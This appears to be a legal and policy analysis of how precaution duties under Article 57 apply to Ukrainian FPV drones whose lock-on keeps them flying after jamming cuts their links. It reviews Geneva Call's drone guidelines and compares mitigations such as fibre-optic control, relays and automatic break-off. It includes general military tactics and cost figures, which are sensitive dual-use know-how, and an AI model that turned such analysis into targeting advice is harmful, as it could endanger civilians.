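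Jensen gives missiles and field guns as examples of attacks that nobody can cancel once begun. In his view, the attacker must keep applying the law until launch, and cancel if circumstances change before then. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, who trace the problem back to the first person who threw a rock in anger. If Article 57 prohibited every weapon that keeps flying after the last human decision, it would prohibit most artillery, and no state has read it that way.

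Some types of Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, can take about 100 minutes to reach a target. Sassòli and Quintin write that the duty to cancel an attack during such a flight should depend on whether the missile's design allows operators to abort or divert it. A crew that can still change the missile's course in the ninetieth minute has to do so if it learns that the target is a hospital.

The same approach works for a drone with lock-on. While its links hold, the pilot has more opportunity to stop than a gunner does, and therefore more responsibility. When they fail, he is in the gunner's position. But a gunner knows exactly when he gives up control, since he fires the gun himself. The drone pilot may lose control when the enemy jams his links, and he can't know beforehand whether that will happen 300 metres from the target or just after lock-on. A careful pilot near a likely jammer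 should therefore treat flipping the switch like pulling a trigger, even if he hopes to correct the drone's path afterwards.

A drone crew that relies on the artillery analogy should still accept the duty to make some estimate of who might be near the point of impact before it fires. Gunners and planners can do this, and Markham and Schmitt mention a method that US forces use to estimate civilian harm from objective data and algorithms.

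There are also reasons to expect more of a drone crew than of a Javelin gunner. Javelin gunners mostly fire at armoured vehicles, and they look at the target directly through a sight. Drone crews also attack vans and cars that civilians might be using, relying on a grainy picture. The difference comes from how crews use the drones, so a crew that locks on to a tank in an open field has much the same legal case as the Javelin gunner.

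### Does a person have to make the judgement?

In 2019 the ICRC argued that the rules on attacks require "context-specific judgements" from the people who plan, decide on and carry them out. These people must judge what is a military target, whether civilian harm would be excessive and how to reduce the risk to civilians further. The ICRC said that AI systems must be designed and used in ways that enable fighters to make these judgements. A pilot who can see a truck and the road around it makes such a judgement when he locks on. Under the ICRC's position, locking on too early seems to be a problem, because the context may have changed by the time the drone arrives.

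The best reply is that soldiers have long acted on other people's earlier judgements. Jensen describes a scenario from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot relies on the aircraft's computer, the bomb's guidance and an earlier review of the target by a team that included a lawyer. If that attack can be lawful, Article 57 can't require a person to be looking at the target when the weapon hits it.

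This reply works for a fixed target such as a bunker, where an hour-old judgement may still be sound, but it is weaker for a truck on a public road. The ICRC can argue, without insisting on a human view at the moment of impact, that a judgement is specific to its context only for as long as the important facts are likely to stay the same. That might be an hour for an ammunition dump in a forest, but only a few seconds for a truck outside a shop.

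Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to carry it out. Governments have not agreed that the law demands a particular degree of human control, and the Pentagon's general counsel said in 2019 that human control should not be an end in itself. If software could one day tell soldiers from civilians and weigh the expected harm better than people do, Jensen sees nothing in Article 57 that would forbid it.

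A reply based on the text can draw on Sassòli and Quintin, who point out that enforcing international law depends entirely on human beings, whom courts and commanders can hold responsible. Article 57 refers to "those who plan or decide" on an attack, and a computer doesn't become aware of anything in the sense that Brazil had in mind. Jensen answers that commanders, developers and the officials who approve a weapon remain responsible for it, so the duty still falls on people even if a machine does the analysis.

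Even if Jensen's premise is correct, a more serious objection to his argument is that with today's trackers, nobody performs the analysis after the link fails. By his own account, states can't develop or use an autonomous weapon that can't apply the precautions, and every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack based on evidence it receives from outside or gathers itself.

If a locked-on drone is legally just a missile, it doesn't need to be able to cancel its attack, even if its camera is pointing at a child. If the same drone could also choose its own targets, Jensen's standard would require it to cancel. He treats that ability partly as a design requirement, which a state should check when it reviews the weapon. But the drone needs it just as much during the blind interval, when no person can stop the attack either. It would be more consistent to ask in both cases whether a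 cheap and reliable way to cancel exists, and to require it if it does.

Jensen's article also quotes Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, two specialists in the law of war, on autonomous vehicles that aren't weapons. They conclude from the duty of constant care that such an aircraft should be able to avoid crashing into civilian objects if it loses its link to the operator. Constant care applies to all military operations, so an armed drone that holds its course after losing its link surely needs at least as much thought about where it will come down. A crew could meet this duty partly by choosing a route that doesn't point at a village.

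### A truck on a village road

Suppose a reconnaissance crew sees Russian soldiers load mortar shells into a civilian truck, which then parks outside a house in an occupied village. Fifteen minutes later a Ukrainian FPV crew finds the truck, and the pilot locks on from 500 metres. At 300 metres a jammer cuts the control and video links. A woman on a bicycle reaches the truck ten seconds later, and the drone kills her.

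The truck is a military objective only while the army uses it. Under HPCR's manual, an attacker needs reasonable grounds to believe that a normally civilian object has become a military objective and remains one. Markham and Schmitt give the example of a civilian vehicle that troops have commandeered, which an enemy may attack until the troops return it to its owner. If the soldiers had unloaded the shells and left, which they could do in fifteen minutes, the crew would have destroyed a civilian truck. The crew therefore needs either continuous video from the reconnaissance drone or a fresh sign that the shells are still there.

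If they are, the crew probably doesn't break the duty to cancel, because nobody could turn the drone away after 300 metres, even if the reconnaissance drone showed the woman coming. If the jammer had blocked only the video, and the navigator had seen her on the other screen, the pilot would have had to decide whether the expected harm was excessive. He might think that harm to one cyclist was not excessive compared with the advantage of destroying a load of mortar shells. But the shells could also explode and kill the people in the house, so he would have to count them too.

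If expected jamming requires a better check before lock-on, the pilot's decision at 500 metres becomes more important. The crew knows that Russian positions nearby often have jammers, and can see from earlier video that about 60 people an hour pass the truck. If the crew waits until the truck drives onto a track with two passers-by an hour, the chance that someone arrives during the blind interval falls from 18 percent to 0.7 percent. Waiting also avoids an explosion beside the house. It is a very effective precaution, and it is feasible if the reconnaissance drone can follow the truck and the shells aren't needed immediately.

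If Russian mortars firing at Ukrainian soldiers are about to run out of ammunition, waiting could get those soldiers killed. What is feasible depends partly on military urgency and the risk to the attacker's own troops, so the crew may be justified in striking in the village. It would still need to conclude that the likely harm to the people in the house was not excessive.

The choice of weapon matters in either case. If a fibre-optic drone is ready and can reach the truck, the commander needs a good reason to send one whose operator may lose the video for the last 12 seconds. If he has only a mortar and a locked-on drone, he should normally choose the drone, because mortar shells are more likely to hit the neighbouring houses.

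Under Article 57, the legality of the attack depends on what the crew could reasonably have expected, so the woman's death does not settle whether the crew broke the law. It might have acted lawfully if it had watched the truck continuously, had no better weapon and faced an urgent threat. If it relied on a fifteen-minute-old report, locked on at a busy time of day for no pressing reason and left a fibre-optic drone unused, it probably broke the law, and would have done so even if the road had stayed empty.

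## What do Ukraine's drone guidelines ask of a crew?

Under Article 57, a crew must work out for itself what is feasible once its links fail. Ukrainian crews also have more specific guidance in a 26-page booklet of rules with a mission checklist. Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that promotes the law of war among soldiers and armed groups, published it in 2025, in English as *Guidelines & Key Issues* and in Ukrainian as *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts*. One of the booklet's rules requires the opposite of what a drone with lock-on does when it loses its link.

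### Who wrote the guidelines, and do they bind anyone?

Two academics and two military lawyers wrote the guidelines, which a charity published. The academics are Oksana Senatorova, a professor at Ukraine's National Defence University, and Iurii Usmanov, who co-founded a centre for humanitarian law. The military lawyers are Volodymyr Lubianychenko, who heads the legal department at the command of the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's drone branch, and Oleksandr Pryzenko, an officer in the same department. The defence ministry's lawyers gave advice.

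The guidelines are advisory. The English text is only "recommended for study and application" by operators and commanders, and the Ukrainian title calls it "methodological recommendations". Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an "advisory document" that went out to units and into training modules, and Geneva Call's *Resources* page lists it as training material. No published order appears to make the guidelines compulsory.

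Ukraine does issue such orders. In 2017 the defence minister signed Order No. 164, which approved an instruction on applying the law of war in the armed forces. The drone guidelines cite that instruction as part of their legal basis. A ministry can also endorse a text without making it an order. According to the Ukrainian Legal Advisory Group's *New Guide*, the defence ministry and the security service endorsed the group's handbook on battlefield evidence for use in their training systems. The drone guidelines only thank the ministry for its advice.

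Much of the booklet binds crews whatever its status, because it repeats the law of war, which the armed forces' internal statute obliges every service member to know and follow. Its status matters more for the rules that go further than the law. A commander who ignores one of those probably breaks no order, but an investigator could still cite the booklet as evidence of what Ukraine's own drone lawyers thought a crew could reasonably do.

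### Which rules apply in the last seconds?

Five of the rules bear directly on a locked-on attack. Three cover every unmanned system, and two cover only autonomous ones.

| Rule | What it asks for | Drones covered | After lock-on, if both links fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.5 | Stop at once if the target proves not to be military or civilian harm would be excessive | All | Nobody can stop the drone |
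| 5.2.6 | Real-time awareness during the attack, so that the crew can suspend or adjust it | All | A second drone may show the target, but the crew can't suspend the attack |
| 5.3.3 | All feasible measures to limit harm after a loss of control, including emergency termination where appropriate | All | Only measures prepared beforehand can help |
| 6.1.1 | Meaningful human control over the choice of target and the moment of engagement | Autonomous | A person chose the target but has no control at impact |
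| 6.5.2 | An automatic switch to a safe mode when communication or control is lost | Autonomous | The drone flies on to the target |

As written, Rule 5.2.6 is stricter than most precautions in Article 57, which apply only as far as they are feasible. Its drafters may have taken that limit for granted, since they based the guidelines on existing law and wrote "feasible" into several neighbouring rules. Without the limit, no crew could use lock-on against a target that it expects a jammer to protect.

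How Rule 6.1.1 applies depends on when the "moment of engagement" occurs. The pilot has full control when he flips the switch but has lost it by impact, which comes 20 seconds later at 500 metres. The rule's stated purpose favours impact as the moment of engagement, because human control is meant to let someone "prevent or terminate" an unlawful attack, and they can terminate an attack only after it has started.

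The Ukrainian version is also stricter than the English one about lost links. In English, a system that loses communication "should" enter a safe mode, "such as" returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself. The Ukrainian sentence uses the verb that the English version translates as "must" in rule 6.1.1, and it lists return, shutdown or self-destruction without "such as". A manufacturer could argue from the English that flying on to a target in an empty field is also a safe mode. The Ukrainian wording, which Ukrainian crews presumably use, rules out that argument.

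Rule 5.1.5 has a similar gap. The English version follows Article 57, so the crew must stop when it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. The Ukrainian version says the crew must stop if the target's status changes or excessive civilian losses become likely, but doesn't mention whether the crew can tell that this has happened. Under a literal reading, a pilot looking at static would break the rule as soon as a school bus stopped beside the truck. The drafters can hardly have wanted to blame him for something he couldn't know, and were probably trying to write a shorter sentence for soldiers.

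### What would a safe mode do to an attacking drone?

If a jammer cut both links when the drone was 300 metres from a truck and 50 metres up, rule 6.5.2 would require the drone to stop attacking. Many cheap FPV drones couldn't return to base because they can't navigate by themselves. If the motors shut down while the drone was flying at 25 metres per second, it would fall for about three seconds and land some 220 metres short of the truck, possibly with a live charge. If it self-destructed in the air, fragments could hit people below.

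A woman cycling past the truck would be safer in all three cases, but someone in a garden 220 metres away might not be. The guidelines don't specify which mode a crew should use over a field and which over a village. For the rule to reduce harm, someone would have to choose the mode before the flight, using a map of the last few hundred metres.

A unit could obey the rule and still use lock-on where its links work, for example to hit a fast vehicle, but it would lose the main benefit, which is completing an attack after jamming cuts the link.

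The drafters may not have been thinking of a drone diving at its target. The rule comes under a heading about loss of control and outside interference, directly after one on protection against hacking and interception. That suggests they were worried about drones that wander off or that the enemy takes over, which would explain why they made no exception for a strike already under way. Without an exception, the rule still applies to such a strike. Either way, a drone that keeps flying towards people after its operator loses control is a reasonable concern.

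### Does the definition of an autonomous system exclude lock-on?

The easiest way to resolve the conflict is through the guidelines' definition of an autonomous unmanned system, which is one that, once activated, can detect, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. On a drone with the TFL-1, the pilot detects, identifies and selects the target, so the safe-mode rule and rule 6.1.1 on human control don't seem to cover the TFL-1.

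This reading is sound up to a point, but it produces odd results because the definition depends on what a system can do, however the crew uses it. The Bumblebee, which can reportedly work without a pilot, would probably count as autonomous on every mission. In the attack near Borysivka, the safe-mode rule would therefore have required it to break off when its link failed, even though its crew had chosen the warehouse themselves. The rule wouldn't have applied to a TFL-1 drone in the same attack, although the danger to anyone walking out of the warehouse would have been the same.

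A crew not covered by the rules on autonomous systems would also miss some useful precautions. The guidelines recommend using such systems only where the level of civilian presence is known, continuous monitoring is possible and people can intervene if circumstances change. They also require extra reconnaissance before use and recommend checking that the emergency termination mechanism works if control is lost. These precautions would be just as sensible for a drone that a pilot locks on to a van in a village.

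The three general rules in the table still apply to a drone that isn't an autonomous system. The checklist also requires meaningful human control "for all autonomous functions". Steering into a target by itself is surely an autonomous function, even on such a drone, so it would be hard for a unit to claim that lock-on is exempt.

### What does the checklist demand, and who can waive it?

Before launch, the crew should confirm that communications work, that the drone is protected against electronic warfare, that emergency termination is active and that the operator keeps the final decision. During the attack, the crew should identify the target again in real time and keep monitoring for civilians, ready to suspend or adjust the strike. It should also record the video, telemetry and control commands.

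The English version requires the crew to cancel or suspend the attack if it has any doubt about the target or "the presence of civilians". This is stricter than Article 57, which requires a crew attacking a military target near civilians to stop only if the expected harm would be excessive. Two lines further down, the English version sets the threshold at a risk of excessive harm, so a careful crew could reach different decisions depending on which line it followed. The Ukrainian version of the first instruction only tells the crew to cancel in case of doubt and doesn't mention civilians.

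An FPV pilot can re-identify a target until he locks on, and afterwards for as long as the picture lasts. A crew that expects a jammer to blind it for the last 12 seconds knows before launch that it won't be able to monitor for civilians during that time. The Ukrainian checklist's item on emergency termination is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. It lists a kill-switch among the possible modes, and a crew could tick the box for one that works by radio and would fail under the same jamming.

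If the crew can't confirm every point, a superior commander may authorise the launch anyway. The checklist doesn't specify the commander's rank, acceptable reasons for an exception or a limit on how many he can make. Since the crew can't confirm points about the flight before take-off, the exception presumably covers only the planning and pre-launch points. The crew would then still have to watch for civilians during the attack. But if the commander approves a launch knowing that the crew will lose its view from the drone, he has in effect excused it from that duty. He can't waive the law, and the guidelines list commanders who approve unlawful orders among those who may be held responsible.

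The waiver could do some good if it made an officer think about a particular strike in a particular village, but the volume of strikes makes that difficult. There were about 68,000 video-verified strikes a month in 2025. If 5 percent needed a superior's permission, officers would face over 110 decisions a day, not counting strikes that missed or went unverified. They would have perhaps 15 minutes between a request and the impact, so many commanders would probably give standing permission instead. The guidelines recommend documenting the decision-making process, so somebody could in principle count how often this happens.

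### What do other armies ask of their crews?

The guidelines are stricter than US policy on lost links. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows a drone that loses its link to continue to the target its pilot marked. Ukraine's guidelines would stop an autonomous drone in the same situation, but they are only advice, while the US directive is binding policy.

The guidelines list foreign and international documents, including an American plan and an instruction on reducing civilian harm, a British doctrine note, a Danish legal manual and a NATO standard for drone control systems. Most deal with policy, law or engineering. The closest to an FPV crew's work is a 2024 Australian text on small-drone tactics for combat teams and smaller units. Just Security's *Drones Are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* calls on states to develop shared norms for using drones and to train operators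 in the law of war, which suggests that states are still far from having common instructions.

Public reports contain little comparable information about Russia. Infobae's *Rusia restringió el envío de operadores de drones en el frente* (2026) describes a directive on drone operators signed by the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, but it concerns their contracts and postings. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian outlet RTVI that the main proposal for controlling combat drones is that a person should always be able to switch the machine off, and that technology is pushing people out of the decision. He was giving his own opinion, which doesn't show what Russian commanders tell their crews.

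### Do crews follow the guidelines?

Geneva Call estimates that 8,950 personnel benefited from the guidelines in 2025 and expects them eventually to reach more than 100,000. It reports early signs that soldiers in the units it works with remember and apply the law. But it says that monitoring is limited in such intense fighting and that commanders are reluctant to release troops for training. According to its *Ukraine* page, it surveys soldiers before and after training but doesn't publish the results because the data are sensitive. That is understandable, but outsiders can't check its claim about the soldiers. Matlack and Gill (2026), in a report on what Europe can learn from Ukraine's drone training, call the training of operators "chronically under-researched".

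The official requirements for operators don't seem to put much emphasis on the law of war. *The Basic Qualification Levels for UAV operators have been finalized*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists weather, knowledge of the drone and basic navigation for the entry level. Recruits may learn the law of war elsewhere in their training.

The army checks strikes afterwards. Oleksandr Syrskyi, its commander-in-chief, said in February 2026 that every confirmed strike must be verified, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. He was speaking about drone units' effectiveness, so the check may establish only whether the drone hit. Harald Mundt, Geneva Call's security officer in Ukraine, says in Swissinfo's *How Ukraine’s army is learning to protect civilians* that a central database keeps video of the whole approach, which makes it easier to hold pilots to account. If jamming cut the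 video link to a drone with lock-on, the recording would end at that point.

Delta, the army's shared map, already implements one precaution in the guidelines. It includes a layer of cultural heritage sites so that planners can avoid them. This works because the sites do not move between planning and impact.

The guidelines require a crew in doubt about a target to hold off until it has checked. In *What Comes After Geneva?*, Reed, a former American military policeman, describes a different attitude among some students at an FPV school near Kyiv run by a non-governmental organisation, where he spent time. After watching a video of a drone hitting an evacuation of wounded people, the students discussed using drones against medical evacuations, and Reed writes that some of them "treated uncertainty as permission". This is one man's account of one improvised school, and people talk differently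 on a smoking break than they act in combat.

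## What could replace the lost look?

Under Ukraine's guidelines, a crew should keep watching for civilians during an attack, but jamming can make that impossible. Seven measures could restore some of the protection. They can be compared by whether a person sees the impact point, whether that person can still stop the weapon, and what the attacker gives up in range, money or hits. Fibre-optic cable does best on the first two, and both armies have bought it in huge quantities because it also helps them hit targets. Measures that protect civilians without helping the attacker have been adopted much less.

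### Fibre-optic drones

*Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025) reports that Russia began flying FPV drones on fiber-optic cables in the spring of 2024. The drones first appeared in large numbers that August, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) explains that those troops depended on a single road, where Russian crews could attack trucks without worrying about jammers. ISW thinks Russian developers pursued cables alongside lock-on to avoid waiting for the software to mature. Armies had already guided missiles by wire for decades.

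Ukraine followed slowly at first, then quickly. In May 2025 less than 5 percent of the drones flown by the Azov brigade's drone battalion had cables, its commander told Altman. By January 2026 the share along the whole front was at most 15 percent, according to a military analyst quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). In September, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) put the share at 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so the figure for the whole front may be much lower. But deliveries have grown across Ukraine's forces. The army received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through central contracts in 2025, and over 92 percent of that number in less than four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*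 (2026). That is almost three times the monthly pace of 2025.

Reports conflict on what share of Russia's attack drones use cables. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted by Gwara Media (2026) said in May that 90 percent of the attack drones Russia used in his part of Kharkiv region had them. ISW cites a Ukrainian brigade in the same region that reported Russian units still relied largely on radio because they lacked trained operators. The share probably varies between sectors and over time.

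The cable can help protect civilians near the target because the crew has a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away until roughly the last 70 metres. Crews have much longer to look in ambushes, where the drone sits and waits for a target. Russian units often use the Knyaz Vandal, which has a range of up to 40 km, in this way. A crew that has watched a road for ten minutes knows far more about who uses it than a crew diving at a truck. However, Russian crews in Kherson also had time to look and still attacked civilians.

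The cable can fail too. *A Revolution in Drone Warfare* (Roche, 2026) cites engineers at the Ukrainian company Technohawk, who say that it tangles in branches, snaps if it bends too sharply, and can break when a car or an animal crosses it. Long flights break it regularly, and then the crew loses the drone, sometimes with a heavy charge still attached. DroneXL (2026) reports that the Ukrainian military has tested a drone that switches to radio if the cable breaks and costs about $60 more. The backup could help a crew steer a stray drone away from houses, but the radio link would probably fail as well near a trench jammer.

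Crews flying fibre-optic drones can also lose control before they lose the picture. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, says in Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* that many Ukrainian designs send commands and video down the fibre at different wavelengths, and that the commands fade faster. A crew near the limit of such a drone's range might therefore see a child and be unable to steer the drone away, like a crew whose control link is jammed.

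The reported hit rates are hard to reconcile. Azov's commander said a working fibre-optic drone had about a 50 percent chance of striking its target, while a radio-controlled drone's chance of reaching its target could fall to 30 percent. Babenko estimated that only 10 to 30 percent of Ukrainian fibre-optic drones reached targets up to 15 km away, against 80 percent of Russian ones at up to 20 km, a figure he took from intercepted Russian radio traffic. Technohawk's chief executive told Roche that Ukrainian drones hit 80 percent of the time and Russian ones 25 percent. Babenko and the Technohawk executive both sell drones, and neither explained how the hits were counted. The commander has less to gain from a flattering number, so his 50 percent is probably the best of these estimates, at least for a good unit in 2025.

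The fibre spool takes up weight that could otherwise go to explosives. Ukrainska Pravda puts the spool's weight at more than a kilogram, while Technohawk's engineers say the canister can weigh up to 5 kg. The extra weight makes the drone slower, clumsier and easier for a soldier with a shotgun to hit. Crews quoted by CEPA, a think tank in Washington, complain that the drones take a long time to prepare. A pilot told The Kyiv Independent that after many launches the fibres on the ground glint in the sun and lead back to the crew, so crews have to keep moving.

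Price may now be the bigger limit. Good fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, partly because of demand from data centres, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026). The fibre for a 30 km flight can cost nearly $1,000. A 50 km spool costs around $2,500, seven times as much as a cheap radio-controlled drone, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). A lock-on module costs $50 to $100. If each airframe costs $350, about three drones with lock-on cost the same as one with 30 km of fibre.

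Ukraine's defence ministry has responded by letting manufacturers adjust their contract prices, which suggests it considers the cable worth the money. But some manufacturers are going back to wireless control or to Starlink terminals, which cost about $300. If fibre stays expensive, more crews will fly drones that can lose the picture before impact.

### Relays and observers

Crews can also use a relay drone to maintain the radio link. EDR Magazine's *RSI Europe launches the Drone Repeater Kit, a field-tested airborne retransmission system* (2026) describes a Lithuanian kit that Ukrainian units already use in combat. The maker claims a range of up to 25 km over mixed terrain. Most of the gain comes from height. By the horizon rule, a relay 100 metres up has a clear view of about 41 km over flat ground, so a drone 20 km away can descend almost to the ground before the earth blocks the signal.

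A relay is much less useful against a jammer beside the target. RSI Europe, the kit's maker, says the relay typically flies about a kilometre from the crew. If the target is 10 km from the crew, the relay is still 9 km from the attacking drone. If all the transmitters were equally powerful, noise from a jammer 250 metres from the drone would be about 1,300 times stronger than the relayed commands, compared with 1,600 times without the relay. The maker says a clear path preserves more of the signal against jamming. That is plausible at the edge of the jammed area, but the clear path makes little difference in the middle of it.

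Relays work better close to the target, if a crew can get them there. Azov's commander told Altman that his pilots land a relay drone on a building's roof before sending another drone inside, and that the picture was then "just perfect". But he was describing how to keep the building from blocking the radio signal. Near a jammer, the relay would also have to receive its crew's signal through the interference.

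Russia uses relays as well. The developer of one relay, Odyssey, says in DefenseMirror's *Russia Develops Drone to Amplify Signals of Attack, Reconnaissance UAVs* that it lets attack drones descend low without losing video or control, and that combat units tested it and recommended buying it. Nobody seems to have published how often crews in either army keep their picture until impact when they use a relay. A relay also requires a second aircraft and more radio channels on a crowded front, and the enemy may follow it home.

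Reconnaissance crews routinely use an observer drone to film the impact point from outside the jammed area, but that drone can't stop the attacking one. Observers mainly help earlier, when the navigator can tell the pilot to wait because someone is walking towards the truck. There is no public count of the attacks that crews have delayed or cancelled for this reason.

Observer drones are also hard to keep in the air where crews need them most. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how Russian forces hunt Ukrainian drone crews to push them back from the front and reduce their reconnaissance flights. A commander with three targets and one reconnaissance drone will probably use the drone to find another target rather than to watch a strike already under way.

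One aircraft could in principle both watch and relay, so that the person who sees the cyclist could also turn the attacking drone away. But there may be a trade-off between the two jobs. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Discovered a Drone Likely to Serve as a Repeater* describes a downed Russian aircraft that probably relayed signals for Molniya and Lancet drones. The type normally carries a proper optical station, but this one had only a cheap FPV camera. Perhaps the relay equipment used up the weight allowance or the budget, or perhaps the Russians didn't need a good view.

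### Locking on later, or only in empty places

A pilot who locks on from 1 km may be unable to stop the drone for 40 seconds. If he waits until 400 metres, just outside a strong trench jammer's range, the longest possible blind interval falls to 16 seconds. On the illustrative village street with 60 passers-by an hour, the chance that someone arrives in that time drops from 49 to 23 percent.

If the jamming starts at 250 metres, it makes no difference whether pilots lock on at 1 km or wait until 400 metres. Waiting matters when the link fails earlier than the pilot expected. Suppose 100 drones approach their targets and 20 lose their links between 1 km and 400 metres. If the pilots lock on at 1 km, those 20 fly on with nobody able to stop them, and at a hit rate of 75 percent, 15 hit. If the pilots wait until 400 metres, none of the 20 attacks, and the army loses those 15 hits.

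Crews can delay lock-on with the equipment they have, but no unit seems to have published a rule that requires it. For a while, poor cameras forced pilots to lock on late. Longer lock-on ranges have removed that accidental protection, and makers advertise them as an improvement. Jammers sometimes make waiting impossible. In 2024, according to ISW, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than next to targets, so crews had trouble keeping a connection from launch. A pilot who gets a good picture for three seconds at 900 metres has a strong reason to lock on immediately.

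An army could also confine lock-on to places where it knows there are no civilians. The operator still couldn't see the impact point or stop the drone, but would have little reason to. Geneva Call's guidelines similarly rule out using autonomous systems in densely populated areas except in cases of imperative military necessity. There seem to be no reports of a unit applying such a limit to lock-on.

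Much of the front might qualify as empty of civilians. Watling reports that Ukrainian officers think of the fighting as taking place in a contested zone, usually about 15 km across and bounded by open ground. Soldiers have trouble moving there, and many civilians have left. But not all have, and a village that was empty in March may have a returning pensioner in June. An area can therefore count as "known to be empty" only if someone has looked recently.

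The rule would hamper Ukraine more at longer range, where it is expanding its attacks fastest. President Zelensky said in May 2026 that strikes at 20 km and beyond had doubled since March and quadrupled since February, according to The Kyiv Independent. Azov's Hornets, which can engage targets semi-autonomously, look for military trucks around occupied Mariupol on highways that civilians presumably also use. Banning lock-on there would mean giving up some of the most valuable targets, unless the crew could keep the video feed until impact.

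### Breaking off when the link fails

The most direct substitute for the operator's final look is to have the drone abandon its attack as soon as it loses contact with its crew. Under the safe-mode rule in Ukraine's guidelines, autonomous systems should do this. For now it is only a proposal, and no published report describes a Ukrainian or Russian strike drone that works this way.

Requiring the drone to abort when jamming cuts its link would not restore the crew's view, but it would keep the drone from striking people the crew could not see. If a drone with lock-on hits 75 percent of the time and jamming cuts the link in one attack out of ten, the rule lowers the hit rate to about 68 percent. If jamming cuts the link in eight attacks out of ten, the rate falls to 15 percent, which is no better than the rate Ukrainian operators reported to CSIS for most small FPV missions without lock-on.

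Armies will therefore object least to the rule where jamming is rare and the rule would seldom apply. They will object most where jamming is heaviest and crews most often lose sight of the target. Automatic break-off in those sectors would let jamming stop an attack, even though armies buy the module to prevent that.

Russia would also adapt. Once its soldiers noticed that Ukrainian drones turned away when jammed, a cheap jammer would protect any truck or trench, and Russia would have a strong reason to hand out more of them. The 80 percent in the example could become 95. If only one side followed the rule, it would lose hits while its own vehicles stayed just as exposed.

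Confining the rule to towns and villages would preserve most of the hits in open country, but it would give an army a reason to park its trucks, with jammers, between houses. Residents would face less danger from drones but might face more from artillery or glide bombs used instead. The compromise is still worth considering, because a commander who is willing to use heavier weapons on a village can already do so. How many hits would be lost depends on how many locked-on strikes take place in populated areas, and neither army publishes that number.

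Fibre-optic drones are the best evidence that armies don't object to human control as such. Armies pay far more for a cable than for a lock-on module, and accept smaller warheads, when the cable gets the drone to the target. The crew's view of the last seconds is a by-product. If a measure only protects bystanders, armies will accept the missed targets only because of law, orders or conscience.

### Software that detects people

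Onboard software could break off an attack when it detects a person near the target. It would use the picture from the drone's own camera, so jamming alone couldn't trigger or disable it. No maker of lock-on equipment for Ukraine claims to offer this yet.

The picture gets good enough to detect people only very late in the approach. A human pilot needs to start turning at about 70 metres. Software might react in 0.2 seconds instead of one second, so it could wait until about 48 metres. At that distance, a person seen through the cheap wide-angle camera from the earlier examples is about six pixels wide and 21 tall, compared with four by 14 at 70 metres. That could be enough to detect someone standing in the open, but probably not someone behind a car door or in a dark doorway.

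Better equipment would help. Thermal cameras make a warm body stand out, but the National Guard programmer who goes by Jack told Euromaidan Press that high-quality sensors are expensive. Most developers run their models on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A more capable computer weighs more, draws more power and leaves less room for explosives, and few armies want to put an expensive one in a drone that will be destroyed in half an hour.

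False alarms are a further problem. At 30 pictures a second, a drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 120 pictures between 150 and 50 metres from the target. If the software wrongly reports a person in one picture out of a thousand, and the errors are independent, it will needlessly abandon about 11 percent of attacks. With one error in a hundred, it will abandon about 70 percent. Developers can require several detections in a row, which removes most false alarms but makes the software more likely to miss a person who is visible only briefly.

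Even software that detected people perfectly couldn't identify them. Soldiers stand next to military trucks, and an army that wants to kill them won't buy a drone that breaks off whenever it detects a person. The software could instead ignore anyone present at lock-on and react only to newcomers, but a person 500 metres away is about half a pixel wide, too small for it to count. Breaking off for any person might be acceptable for attacks on unoccupied equipment, such as a parked truck or a generator.

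The defender could also exploit this measure. Russia has already used paint and tyres to disguise its aircraft from image matching, and placing a shop mannequin beside each truck would be cheaper. Still, an army that fears hitting its own infantry might pay for software that withholds a strike when it detects people. It could then use the same function where civilians live.

### The options compared

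The table lists the main drawbacks of the seven options. No published results show how many civilians any of them has spared.

| Option | Does a person see the impact point? | Can that person stop the weapon? | What does it cost? | Use in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone | Yes, unless the cable breaks | Yes, until about the last 70 m | Nearly $1,000 for 30 km of cable, a smaller warhead and a slower drone | Very common; estimates of success run from 10 to 80 percent |
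| Relay drone | Usually, behind hills; often not beside a strong jammer | Only while the relayed link holds | A second aircraft, more radio channels and a risk to the crew's position | In combat use; praise from makers and one commander, but no hit rates |
| Observer drone | Yes | Only if commands still reach the attacking drone | A reconnaissance drone that could be finding other targets | Routine; no count of attacks stopped |
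| Later lock-on | Until the link fails | Until the link fails | Every drone that loses its link before lock-on | Possible now; no published rule |
| Lock-on only in empty places | No | No | Targets in towns and on busy roads | Recommended for autonomous systems; no reported use |
| Breaking off when the link fails | No | No, but the drone abandons the attack | Most of the hits where jamming is heaviest | Recommended for autonomous systems; no reported use |
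| Software that detects people | No | No, but the software may break off | Better cameras and computers, false alarms and vulnerability to dummies | Proposal only |
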